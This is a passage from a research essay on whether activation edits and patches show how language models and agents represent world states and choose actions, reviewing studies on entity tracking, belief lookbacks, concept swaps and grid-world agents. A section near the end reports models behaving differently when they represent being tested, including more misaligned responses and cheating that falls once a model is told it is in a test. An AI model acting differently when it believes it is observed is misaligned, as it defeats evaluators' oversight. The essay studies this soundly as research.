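which turns any desired change in the values of the four moves into an edit.

This edit shifted the models' choices more reliably, mainly in later layers. Edits of the same size in random directions, or in directions learned from shuffled pairs, had no consistent effect. In another test, the probe picked the best move at each step and the edit pushed the model toward it. The smallest model then reached the goal on 30 of 100 maps instead of 14, and the largest on 68 instead of 59. In the simulated web shop, the largest model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

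However, the edit changes how much an action is worth, whereas the value row requires a change in how much an outcome is worth. The cached policy in the example stores an action value for each door. Raising the value for "right" would make both that policy and a planner that had finished its calculation go right. The edit might also just favour a particular move. A better test, based on the prompts with a blocked square, would be to write only "this square is blocked" into the model's activations and see whether it chooses the detour without being given any values.

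*BACH-V* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to editing a model's values. It finds a direction for a human value in a language model's activations, adds the direction at many tokens, and gives the model the same choice repeatedly to see how its answers shift. A shift would show that the choice depends on the represented value, but it could come from association if one option contains words related to that value.

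A version of the double edit from the example could rule out association. A prompt would describe the doors and corridors, with the apple behind the left door. The researcher would lower the model's representation of the apple's worth only at the word "apple", then repeat the edit on a prompt that swaps where the corridors lead, so that the apple is behind the right door. A model that compares outcomes should turn away from the left door in the first case and the right door in the second. No published experiment on a language model seems to have tested this combination.

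## Does the method work on language models trained on general text?

In Othello, a researcher knows the board after every move and can list all the legal next moves for any edited board. Most of the information Othello-GPT uses to predict the next move is also available at the last token position, so an edit there can change the whole board at once. Ordinary text usually lacks these advantages.

Suppose a language model reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru," and a researcher edits it to represent Alice as living in Peru. Almost any next sentence would be as acceptable as before, so there is no list of correct continuations to score the output against. Researchers therefore add a question, such as where Alice lives, whose answer depends on the edited fact. They can score the answer, but it covers only a small part of what the model might write. This makes it much harder than in Othello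 to show that the whole output changes to fit an edit.

Large models also don't seem to gather the state in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tested this with texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, describes objects going in or out, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object from the text was in the box named in that sentence with almost 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probes for which of the seven boxes held each object stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The model apparently collects the facts about one box when the unfinished sentence names it, and never assembles a representation of all the boxes, comparable to a board state, at least not in a form that linear probes can detect.

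The facts stay spread over the words that introduced them, and the model can attend to those words from any later position. An edit at a single later position therefore competes with information from the original text. Several of the most successful edits change what the model retrieves from earlier words or which words it attends to.

### Exchanging two people's countries

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, edited the link between a person and a fact in Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They built on an earlier finding that the activations at a name or a country have two parts. For the k-th person E and the country A that goes with that person,

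activation at E = f(E) + b(k)

activation at A = g(A) + b′(k).

The terms f(E) and g(A) identify the words, and the binding vectors b(k) and b′(k) mark which name goes with which country. If a researcher swaps the binding vectors of "Alice" and "Bob", the model should answer as if Alice lived in Peru and Bob in Laos, although both names are still in place.

To find the directions that binding vectors use, Feng and colleagues first erased the links. They moved the binding vectors of the two names to their midpoint and did the same for the two countries, so that the model could only guess. Then they looked for pairs of small changes, x at the names and y at the countries, that restore the right answers when combined. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right country, these pairs come from the matrix of second derivatives

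H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ F(x, y).

Exchanging 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions was enough to switch what the model linked to two names. The researchers wrote texts about three people, exchanged the activations in these dimensions between two of the names at every layer, and asked about all three people. They reported the lowest accuracy among the three questions, so an edit that damaged the answer about the third person would have scored badly. The exchanges worked even though the directions came from texts about only two people. Exchanging random directions never switched the links without also changing other content, however many directions the researchers used.

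This is good evidence that the answers depend on links the model represents between people and facts. It is weaker evidence that the output reorganizes after an edit. One edit changes two answers and leaves a third unchanged, but all three questions are of the same kind.

Feng and colleagues also used these links to decode lists of facts from the model, and found that the decoded facts sometimes differed from the model's answers. Each text contained six facts about two people. When the text began with "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers gave all six facts correctly for only 7% of texts, down from 100%. The decoded lists were still completely right 98% of the time, about as often as without the instruction. The output therefore depends on the represented facts and on something else that determines how the model uses them. The researchers didn't test whether exchanging links in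 this setting changes the wrong answers, as it should if the model computes them from the right facts.

Edits like these may need adjusting for each text. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that the activations for such links change position from one context to another but keep much the same internal structure.

### Changing where the model looks

The best-controlled edit in a large model concerns what characters in a story believe. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about such stories. In one example, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes her own container holds, the model answers "coffee". When asked what she believes Bob's container holds,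 it should answer "unknown".

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks of the character and container that belong with that drink. To answer the question, the model uses the marks for Carla and her container to find the mark for "second drink", then uses that mark to retrieve the word itself. They call each of these retrievals a lookback.

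To test this, they wrote a second story with new drinks and with the characters and containers in the opposite order. The right answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. They then copied the activations at the colon just before the answer from the second story's run into the first story's run, one layer at a time. Copying at layers after 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the model had already retrieved the word. Copying at layers between 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. The copied activations had supplied the mark for "first drink", and the model used it to retrieve the drink from the original story.

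"Beer" is not the right answer in either run, so the patch can't have copied an answer from one run to the other. The later layers must have computed it from the edited information, much as in the square experiment by Shih and colleagues. The edit also doesn't compete with the original text, because it changes a pointer into the text and the model still needs the text to find the word.

Patches at the drink words themselves, in layers 33 to 38, made the model retrieve the other drink, as the account predicts. Prakash and colleagues also studied stories that state whether one character can see the other. In these stories, the model forms another mark for who sees whom and uses it to look up what the observed character did. They report the same mechanism in two other models, with 14 and 405 billion parameters.

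Editing a character's beliefs could help test whether a network simulates someone who chooses, such as the player in the apple example who slept through the swap. These experiments show that such edits are possible, but the questions were about what characters believe, not what they would do, so a network can answer them without modeling anyone's choices.

### A removal mark that works everywhere

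A model that looks up facts as they are needed has trouble when those facts change. After the instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2", CodeLlama-13B puts a kind of removal mark on the word "jar". *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that this mark makes "jar" a less likely answer regardless of which box the question is about. This shortcut causes no errors in the usual test texts, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object.

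The researchers used this finding to predict mistakes that nobody had tested for. For example, if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the model should wrongly leave the hat out of Box 3. They then erased the mark in one layer and checked whether the missing object came back. The table shows the results for the layer where the edit worked best.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B leaves the object out | Edit restores it | Llama-3.1-70B leaves the object out | Edit restores it |
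|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object removed from a box it isn't in | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes, removed from one | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object removed, then put into another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

These mistakes fit the interpretation that a network runs on many local rules. The rule is simpler than the change it stands for, and it gives the right answer on typical texts. The mistakes also show how a successful edit can mislead. In an ordinary text, erasing the mark puts the jar back in Box 2, which looks like an edit to the box's contents. Only the unusual texts show that it edits a rule about the word "jar". Kim and Schuster similarly worried that the beaker patch by Li, Nye and Andreas might have copied a trace of the word "drain".

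The larger model made fewer of these mistakes and almost none in the last row, so it must have a better way to track objects that come back than the removal mark. The edit also helps the smaller model least in that row. To get such a text right, a model has to represent that the object was put back after it was removed, and erasing the mark doesn't add information about the order of events.

Models can learn to combine changes properly when their training requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas trained or fine-tuned models on sequences of shuffles and found that some first narrow down the answer by computing whether the final order takes an even or an odd number of swaps. If three objects start in the order A, B, C, an even number of swaps can only lead to ABC, BCA or CAB, which rules out half of the six possible orders. These models then combine blocks of shuffles to find the right order among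 the remaining three.

The shortcut makes edits less predictable. Suppose a researcher changes the first shuffle by patching its position in a middle layer. The patch can work as it does in a model without the shortcut if the new shuffle keeps the total number of swaps even, but it isn't enough if the total becomes odd, because the last position already has the old result. Whether a model learns the shortcut varies by chance between training runs, so an edit that works on one model may fail on another trained on the same data.

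It is unclear why ordinary models don't combine changes like this. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* suggests that the box texts don't require them to, because the texts name every object and operation, so a model can look these up instead.

### Swapping the middle step of an answer

Some questions require a fact that neither the question nor the answer mentions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

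Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made similar swaps in larger numbers. For every word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream affects the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, which gave one direction per word at each layer. To swap two concepts, they put the two directions into a matrix V, read off how much of each the activation h contains, and exchanged the two amounts:

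c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c swapped − c).

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Whatever lies outside the two directions stays the same.

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the direction for "spider" is active, although the word is not in the prompt. Swapping that direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this type, such swaps produced the right new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

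The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", in which case swapping the animals would insert the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers in which the two edits worked. The animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model first finds the animal and then uses it to find the number.

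A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. When "France" was replaced with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the model ranked the right new answer first after 76 of 192 swaps, and after 101 when the swaps were applied at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

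The country swaps are evidence of more than dependence on one fact, because several outputs change together in the right way. But as in the three-square game, the swaps could have changed several separate records, each used for one output, instead of a single record that all the outputs share.

Other swaps changed only part of the output. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the words of the accompanying question. The model said "French" when asked for the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for all eight passages the researchers tried.

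The swap left the passage unedited, so the model could have continued in Spanish by rereading it. A second experiment addresses this by making the swap at every position. The text had lines of about equal length, and the swap turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties. The model's answer about the length of a line changed from 46 to 65, but it still broke new lines in the same places. The directions for number words weren't active during line-breaking, so the swap had no effect there. The model evidently also tracks line length in another form. An experimenter who scored only answers to questions would have wrongly concluded that the edit had changed the represented length everywhere.

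Two further swaps come closer to testing choice. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model rhymed it with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The direction for "fight" was active before the model began the second line. After a swap to "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme had changed from "coming" to "morning", so it depended on the model's representation of the word that would follow. However, as with the edited plans in Sokoban, the swap supplies a plan and can't show how the model arrived at the original one. "Morning light" is also a common phrase, so a simple association between the two words might be enough to explain the change.

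In the other case, the prompt stated that the model's last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and the model had to choose again between A and B. It repeated A if happy and switched to B if sad. Swapping the directions related to "repeat" and "switch" reversed both choices. Here, too, the edit replaces the decision. Swapping "happy" for "sad" would be a better test, because the model would then have to infer that it should switch. Even then, the model might only be following a rule of repeating what worked, which doesn't require predicting the outcome of either choice.

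### Who did what to whom

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether their word directions also capture roles, such as who treated whom. A model that represents only "doctor", "nurse" and "treat" can't distinguish a doctor who treats a nurse from a nurse who treats a doctor. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) on three open models with 12 or 27 billion parameters.

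Probes on the full residual stream at the end of a sentence classified a person as acting or acted upon with 98% to 99% accuracy. Probes on only the part captured by the most active word directions reached 57% to 59%, slightly less than probes on an equally small random part. But the high accuracy held only for pairs of people in the probe's training data. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on doctors, nurses, teachers and students and tested it on drivers and passengers, accuracy on the full stream was about 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The probe had therefore not found a general direction for "the one who acts".

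The researchers also tried to edit roles. In one model, pushing the activations along a learned role direction moved the log odds of naming a given person by about 1 either way, while a random push had almost no effect. But the edit might have made the person's name more likely whatever their role in the sentence. The researchers therefore measured whether it reduced the difference between sentences in which the person acts and those in which the person is acted upon. It reduced the difference no more than a control edit that used the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence.

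This failure is hard to interpret because a check on the strength of the edits also failed. Swapping one person's word direction for another's should at least have made the other person's name more likely, but the probability rose by less than half a percentage point in every model. In a separate test, removing the ten most active word directions at the person's name lowered the largest instruction-trained model's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions had little effect. The word directions therefore seem to matter for roles in at least one model, but nobody has yet used them to exchange two people's roles, as Feng and colleagues did with two people's countries.

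### Do the implications of an edited fact follow?

RippleEdits and MQuAKE, two sets of test questions from 2023, check whether a model that has learned a changed fact also gets its implications right. For example, a model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also say that it is in Italy. The editing methods of the time often changed the fact but failed on its implications. Most of these methods change a model's weights, not its activations. A failure may mean only that the method taught the model a new answer to one kind of question.

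Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, asked the same question about activations. They used chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia, and learned a direction v for belonging to each country. To move Tokyo from Japan to France, they changed the activations h at the last token of "Tokyo" in every layer:

h′ = h + β‖h‖(v for France − v for Japan).

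The number β sets the edit's strength, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. After the edit, they asked the model separately for Tokyo's country, region and continent. A move to France should change all three, but a move to China should change only the country. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B met these expectations.

| What the new country should change | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
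| Country only | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| Country and region | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| Country, region and continent | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

An answer counts as changed if the model prefers the new label to the old one, and as kept if the shared label still ranks first. The "kept" figures are easy to overrate because a weak edit leaves almost every answer unchanged. A simpler method in the same study kept the region and continent 87% of the time, but it changed the country in just 29% of the cases where only the country should change.

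In the last row, the edit was meant to change the country, but the continent changed about twice as often as the country did. If the model had worked out the continent from the edited country, the continent should have changed mainly where the country did. Assuming both tests used the same places, the continent must have changed without the country in about a third of cases. The direction for France probably also contains something like "European", which directly affects the model's answer about the continent.

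The edits therefore show that the model's answers depend on these directions, but they only partly support the claim that the rest of the output changes to fit the new fact. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the change spreads from one level to the next. Sometimes the answers at every level do fit the edit. For example, when they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia.

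Success also varies a lot between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits of the same size in random directions almost never worked, so the effect there depends on the direction of the edit, not just its size. In Qwen3 14B, a probe found the right group for 80% of organisms, but edits with this method changed the model's answer in only 12% of cases.

### The same edit later in a conversation

So far, each edit was tested in short texts similar to those used to find its direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction's effect can change during a conversation. They learned a direction in Gemma 3 27B from simple yes-or-no questions. With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After a conversation in which the assistant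 praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god, the same edit made "yes" less likely. After a different conversation about whether the model was conscious, the edit had roughly its usual effect on questions about that topic.

The researchers saw similar reversals without editing anything. They trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones. If φ is the probe's score for an answer, their measure adds up

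φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)

over a set of questions, so it is positive when the probe ranks the true answers higher. For general science questions it stayed positive throughout both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative, which means that the probe now scored the false answers as true. The model's own answers about chakras changed as well, from 78% correct to none.

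Replaying a script from another model had the same effect, so the model didn't have to write its own side of the conversation. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the measure swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing whatever role the conversation suggests, and that its representations change to fit.

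A researcher who mistook Othello-GPT's "mine" direction for a "black" direction would see her edits reverse whenever the turn changed. The role a language model is playing could be a similar hidden variable. If so, edits might be reliable again once the researcher accounts for the role, but nobody has shown this yet. The evidence for reversed edits also comes from only one of two conversations.

For now, researchers need to retest an edit that works at the start of a conversation at the point where they want to use it, with a new null intervention for comparison. Patching from a run on the same conversation with one fact changed may be safer than steering, because it doesn't require assuming that a direction still represents what it did in an empty prompt.

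## Do edits change what language model agents do?

Each action a language model agent chooses changes the situation it faces next. Editing the model's representation of that situation could therefore change the series of actions it takes. A change like that would be better evidence of how it chooses than a changed answer to a question.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on text grids in which letters mark the agent, the goal, a key and a locked door. Before each move up, down, left or right, the model sees the whole grid and writes some reasoning. The agent picks up the key by moving over it, and the door opens when the agent stands next to it with the key.

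The model reached the goal in every run on this task. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect it has learned from text about games that keys mean progress. Some of its apparently sensible planning around keys may therefore be habit.

### A decoded map and the moves that fit it

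Arghal and colleagues did most of their probing on simpler grids without a key. A nonlinear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt identified the contents of each square with about 70% accuracy. A linear probe reached only 39% on grids where the nonlinear one reached 76%. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were imprecise, but on average less than two steps from the true ones.

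The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The paper therefore attributes many failures to an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The agent's moves fit the real grid about 87% of the time, more often than they fit the decoded map. When a move didn't fit the decoded map, it fit the real grid in 61% to 87% of cases, depending on grid size. The model therefore probably uses information that the probe misses. Some mistakes will also fit the decoded map by chance, because there are only four moves and two of them are often equally good.

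Arghal and colleagues also patched the model's representation of the agent's or the goal's position. They used pairs of seven-by-seven grids that differ in one of these positions and have no optimal move in common, and copied activations from one run into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, whether at the grid tokens or at the last token before the answer. In a control where the same move was optimal in both grids, the move stayed the same in all 144 cases.

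This experiment does edit an agent's world state, but neither result shows much about how the agent chooses. Copying the grid's tokens in every layer is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying the last token in every layer transfers a decision the model has already made. The single-layer patches avoid both problems but leave the old position available in other layers. A more informative edit would cover enough layers to replace the represented position without replacing the whole input or the answer.

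### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model on a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a door. They wanted to distinguish whether an agent fails because it is wrong about the situation, because it prefers the wrong outcome, or because it doesn't act on what it represents.

Their method has two parts. Probes for the agent's position, the key and the door together give a probability for each possible state s. A second model assigns each state a value g, fitted so that the agent's actual moves tend to lead to states with high values. If s(a) is the state that follows move a, the belief-action gap is

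R = max over all moves a′ of E[g(s(a′))] − E[g(s(a))],

where a is the move the agent made and E averages over the decoded states. The gap is the expected value lost by making that move instead of the best one.

Suppose the probes give a 75% chance that the agent is on square P and a 25% chance that it is on Q. The table shows invented values for the squares that two moves would lead to.

| Move | From P (75%) | From Q (25%) | Expected value |
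|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

An agent that goes right has a gap of 3.00 − 1.25 = 1.75. One that goes up has a gap of zero, even if it is really on Q, because the gap measures only whether a move fits the decoded belief, which may be wrong. If the agent knew its square, it could go up from P and right from Q, for an expected value of 3.50. Okcu and colleagues separately report the 0.50 difference between 3.50 and 3.00 as the value of perfect information.

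They compared moves the model had to make without reasoning with moves it made after reasoning. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 after it. The decoded state also became less precise. On states not seen in training, the probes identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, and their accuracy on whether the agent had the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. They conclude that a more precise internal picture of the grid does not explain why the moves become more consistent.

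The size of the fall is hard to interpret, though. The researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. On new states, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it, where random guessing would get 25%. A value model that predicts an agent's moves badly will tend to show a large gap, so some of the fall may come from the better fit after reasoning. The researchers also inferred the values from the agent's own moves, so the values can't show that the agent compared the outcomes of those moves.

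Other results from the same study are more direct. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly said that the way was blocked when asked separately. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer about the four neighbouring squares, the key or the door switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. The changes in move therefore rarely came from correcting one of these facts. They could still have come from a new view of the route further ahead, which the questions didn't cover.

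### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the agent's move during its reasoning. In some experiments they edited activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could detect how close the model was to a decision. In others they added a sentence stating that a different move was correct.

| Edit | Agent switches to the intended move |
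|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the activations at the last 12 tokens | 0% |
| Replace all activations there, in the best layer | 20.8% |
| Add a sentence, when the model gives its eventual move a probability of at least 95% | 62.5% |
| Add a sentence, when that probability is below 70% | 100% |

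A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence matters. Longer text also had a strong effect. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged to the reasoning, compared with only 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that belonged to the prompt.

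However, this comparison favours adding text. The added sentence states the answer, and all layers process it. The activation edits cover at most 12 tokens, while half of the model's reasoning traces are longer than 1,480 tokens. The model can still attend to the unedited reasoning, which may support the old move.

None of these activation edits changed the represented key, door or position, which is a more basic limitation. They targeted the move itself, at a place chosen because it shows how firmly the model has decided. Their failure therefore doesn't show that the agent ignores its represented state. The added sentences don't show that it uses that state either, because an agent can follow a recommendation without using the grid.

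### When the written reasoning holds the state

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Computation, Not Memory*. They gave two Qwen models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, a small file system. The agent has to archive all unlocked log files and leave locked files alone. Background events sometimes lock or unlock a file, but the agent is told only that the file's lock has changed, so it has to work out the current state from the history.

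Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning before each command, that share fell to about 2%, even when the researchers deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. Most of the benefit therefore comes from working out the situation again at each step rather than from keeping earlier reasoning.

Mouseli and Moayedi also wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning it wrote for the locked version, but moved it in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning for the unlocked version. With that same reasoning and an unlocked file, it moved the file in 45 pairs, so the history made almost no difference once the reasoning was fixed.

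The agent may not simply read its world state from the text of its reasoning. When the researchers changed only the statements about the lock in finished reasoning, the model's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. One edited trace listed a file as unlocked but still contained the statement that the agent should not touch it. The command seems to follow the conclusion of the reasoning, so editing the stated facts has little effect once that conclusion is written.

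An agent could also fail to respond to a perfect world-state edit because it doesn't connect the state to the action, at least when it can't reason first. On a set of saved histories, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts without reasoning. Giving it a correct table of all the locks lowered this to 32%, while letting it reason lowered it to 6%.

In runs without reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi also copied activations from a history with a locked file into one where the file was unlocked, then measured the log-probability of the command to move the file. In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, patching activations for the text between the statement about the lock and the command produced up to 57% of the effect of changing the lock in the history itself. This is good evidence that the action depends on a represented fact, although they measured a shift in probability, not how often the command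 changed.

The patches also showed that directions that changed the model's answer about whether a file was locked had at most 2% of the full effect when the researchers applied them to the action. The answer and the action depend on different activations, so if a researcher tunes an edit until the model answers correctly, the edit may hardly affect what the agent does.

If written reasoning holds much of an agent's working state, researchers should edit the state before the reasoning starts, let the model write new reasoning, and check whether the edited fact appears in it. An agent might also compare outcomes in its written reasoning, for example by writing out the lengths of two routes and choosing the shorter one. A researcher could change one written length before the model draws a conclusion, so that the other route is shorter, and see whether the model chooses that one.

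A model may write its reasoning after it has already decided. Okcu and colleagues identified 753 decisions in which the model clearly settles on a move in its reasoning. In nearly all of them, the model was already consistently choosing that move when forced to answer earlier, typically about 520 tokens before. A written comparison may therefore justify a choice the model has already made, and only an edit can show whether the move depends on the comparison.

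### When the edited fact is that the situation is a test

Developers have also edited a model's internal representation of whether it is being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic suppressed this representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and misaligned responses sometimes became more common. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, also covers this kind of edit. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, lists more cooperation with misuse but limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to show a harmless coding habit mainly in tests, and an edit made it behave in tests as it would in normal use. More recent reports give less causal evidence. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)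 for Claude Mythos 5.1, the analysis of internal activations identifies signs of test awareness but describes no edit to them. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card says little about how behaviour changed. Changing the prompt can also have a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a test of behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but barely affected the previous version. These results suggest that a model's behaviour can depend on how it represents its situation. The model might be considering the consequences of misbehaving in a test, or it might just have learned to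 behave differently in tests, and changing only whether it thinks it is being tested can't distinguish the two.

### A test with a key, a door and a goal

A few changes could make the grid world a better test. Suppose the agent stands at a junction with a key above it, a locked door to the right and an open passage to the left. The prompt says that the agent has no key, that the door leads to a goal worth 10 points, and that the passage leads to a side exit worth 1 point. Reaching either one ends the run. The best route is to fetch the key and go through the door.

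The researcher would leave the text unchanged and edit the facts the model represents. She would first make the model represent the agent as already having the key. Next she would swap where the door and the passage lead, and then lower the goal's value to −10. Finally, she would make the last two edits together. The table shows where three kinds of agent would go first.

| Edited fact | Local rules | Map with a fixed destination | Comparison of outcomes |
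|---|---|---|---|
| None | key | key | key |
| Agent has the key | door | door | door |
| Door and passage lead to each other's ends | key | passage | passage |
| Goal is worth −10 | key | key | passage |
| Ends swapped and goal worth −10 | key | passage | key |

An agent with local rules goes to the key if it has none and to the door if it has one. An agent with a fixed destination uses an internal map to reach the goal, but never considers whether the goal is worth reaching. Either agent would fit the view that the represented state determines the response without a comparison of outcomes. An agent that compares outcomes goes back to the key after the double edit, because the door now leads to the side exit and the passage leads to a goal where the agent loses 10 points. As in the earlier example with the apple, this row can be used to detect edits that only push the agent toward the passage.

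An agent with a stored response to every combination of facts would also pass, so the researcher should vary the points and route lengths and use combinations that are unlikely to appear in the training data. The model's tendency to go for keys could also send it upward in the first and last rows for the wrong reason. To check for this, she could replace the key in some grids with another object that the prompt describes as opening the door. If the agent still takes the predicted routes, that tendency can't explain them.

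Before editing any activations, she should make each change in the prompt itself. If the agent doesn't avoid the goal when told in the prompt that reaching it loses 10 points, a failed edit to the goal's value would be uninformative. The results with changed prompts also set a natural limit on how much the edits can be expected to change the agent's behaviour. Other controls would be the null intervention, random edits of the same size, and edits to a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of a wall.

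The edits should be patches from runs in which only the relevant fact differs, but a patch could transfer the model's chosen move instead of the fact. To check for this, the researcher could take the activations for a goal worth −10 from a mirror image of the grid, where the passage is on the right. A patch that copies the move will send the agent right, toward the locked door, whereas one that copies the goal's worth should send it left, toward the passage. Arghal and colleagues found that mirroring a grid doesn't significantly affect how well the model plays, so the mirrored runs should be a suitable source of activations.

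A researcher would have to run a separate grid search over layers and tokens for each patch and judge the results by the agent's moves, since its answers to questions may depend on other activations. She should also use separate probes to check that the patch leaves the other facts unchanged. Patching all layers at the tokens that state a fact would amount to rewriting the prompt, so the edit should cover only a limited range of layers.

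The agent should then choose a route under three conditions: without reasoning, with new reasoning written after the edit, and with its old reasoning left in place. If the route changes only with new reasoning, the edited fact probably affects the choice through the written reasoning. The researcher could test this by changing the comparison in that reasoning and checking whether the route changes too. If the route also changes without reasoning, the model can use the edited fact to choose within a single pass.

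The edit also has to last for the whole route. The model gets a newly drawn grid before every move, and each new prompt still shows the agent without a key, so the researcher has to repeat the edit at each step. The simulator also has to open the door as if the agent had the key. Otherwise the agent would run into a locked door, and its next move would show how it reacts to a contradiction, not which route it had chosen.
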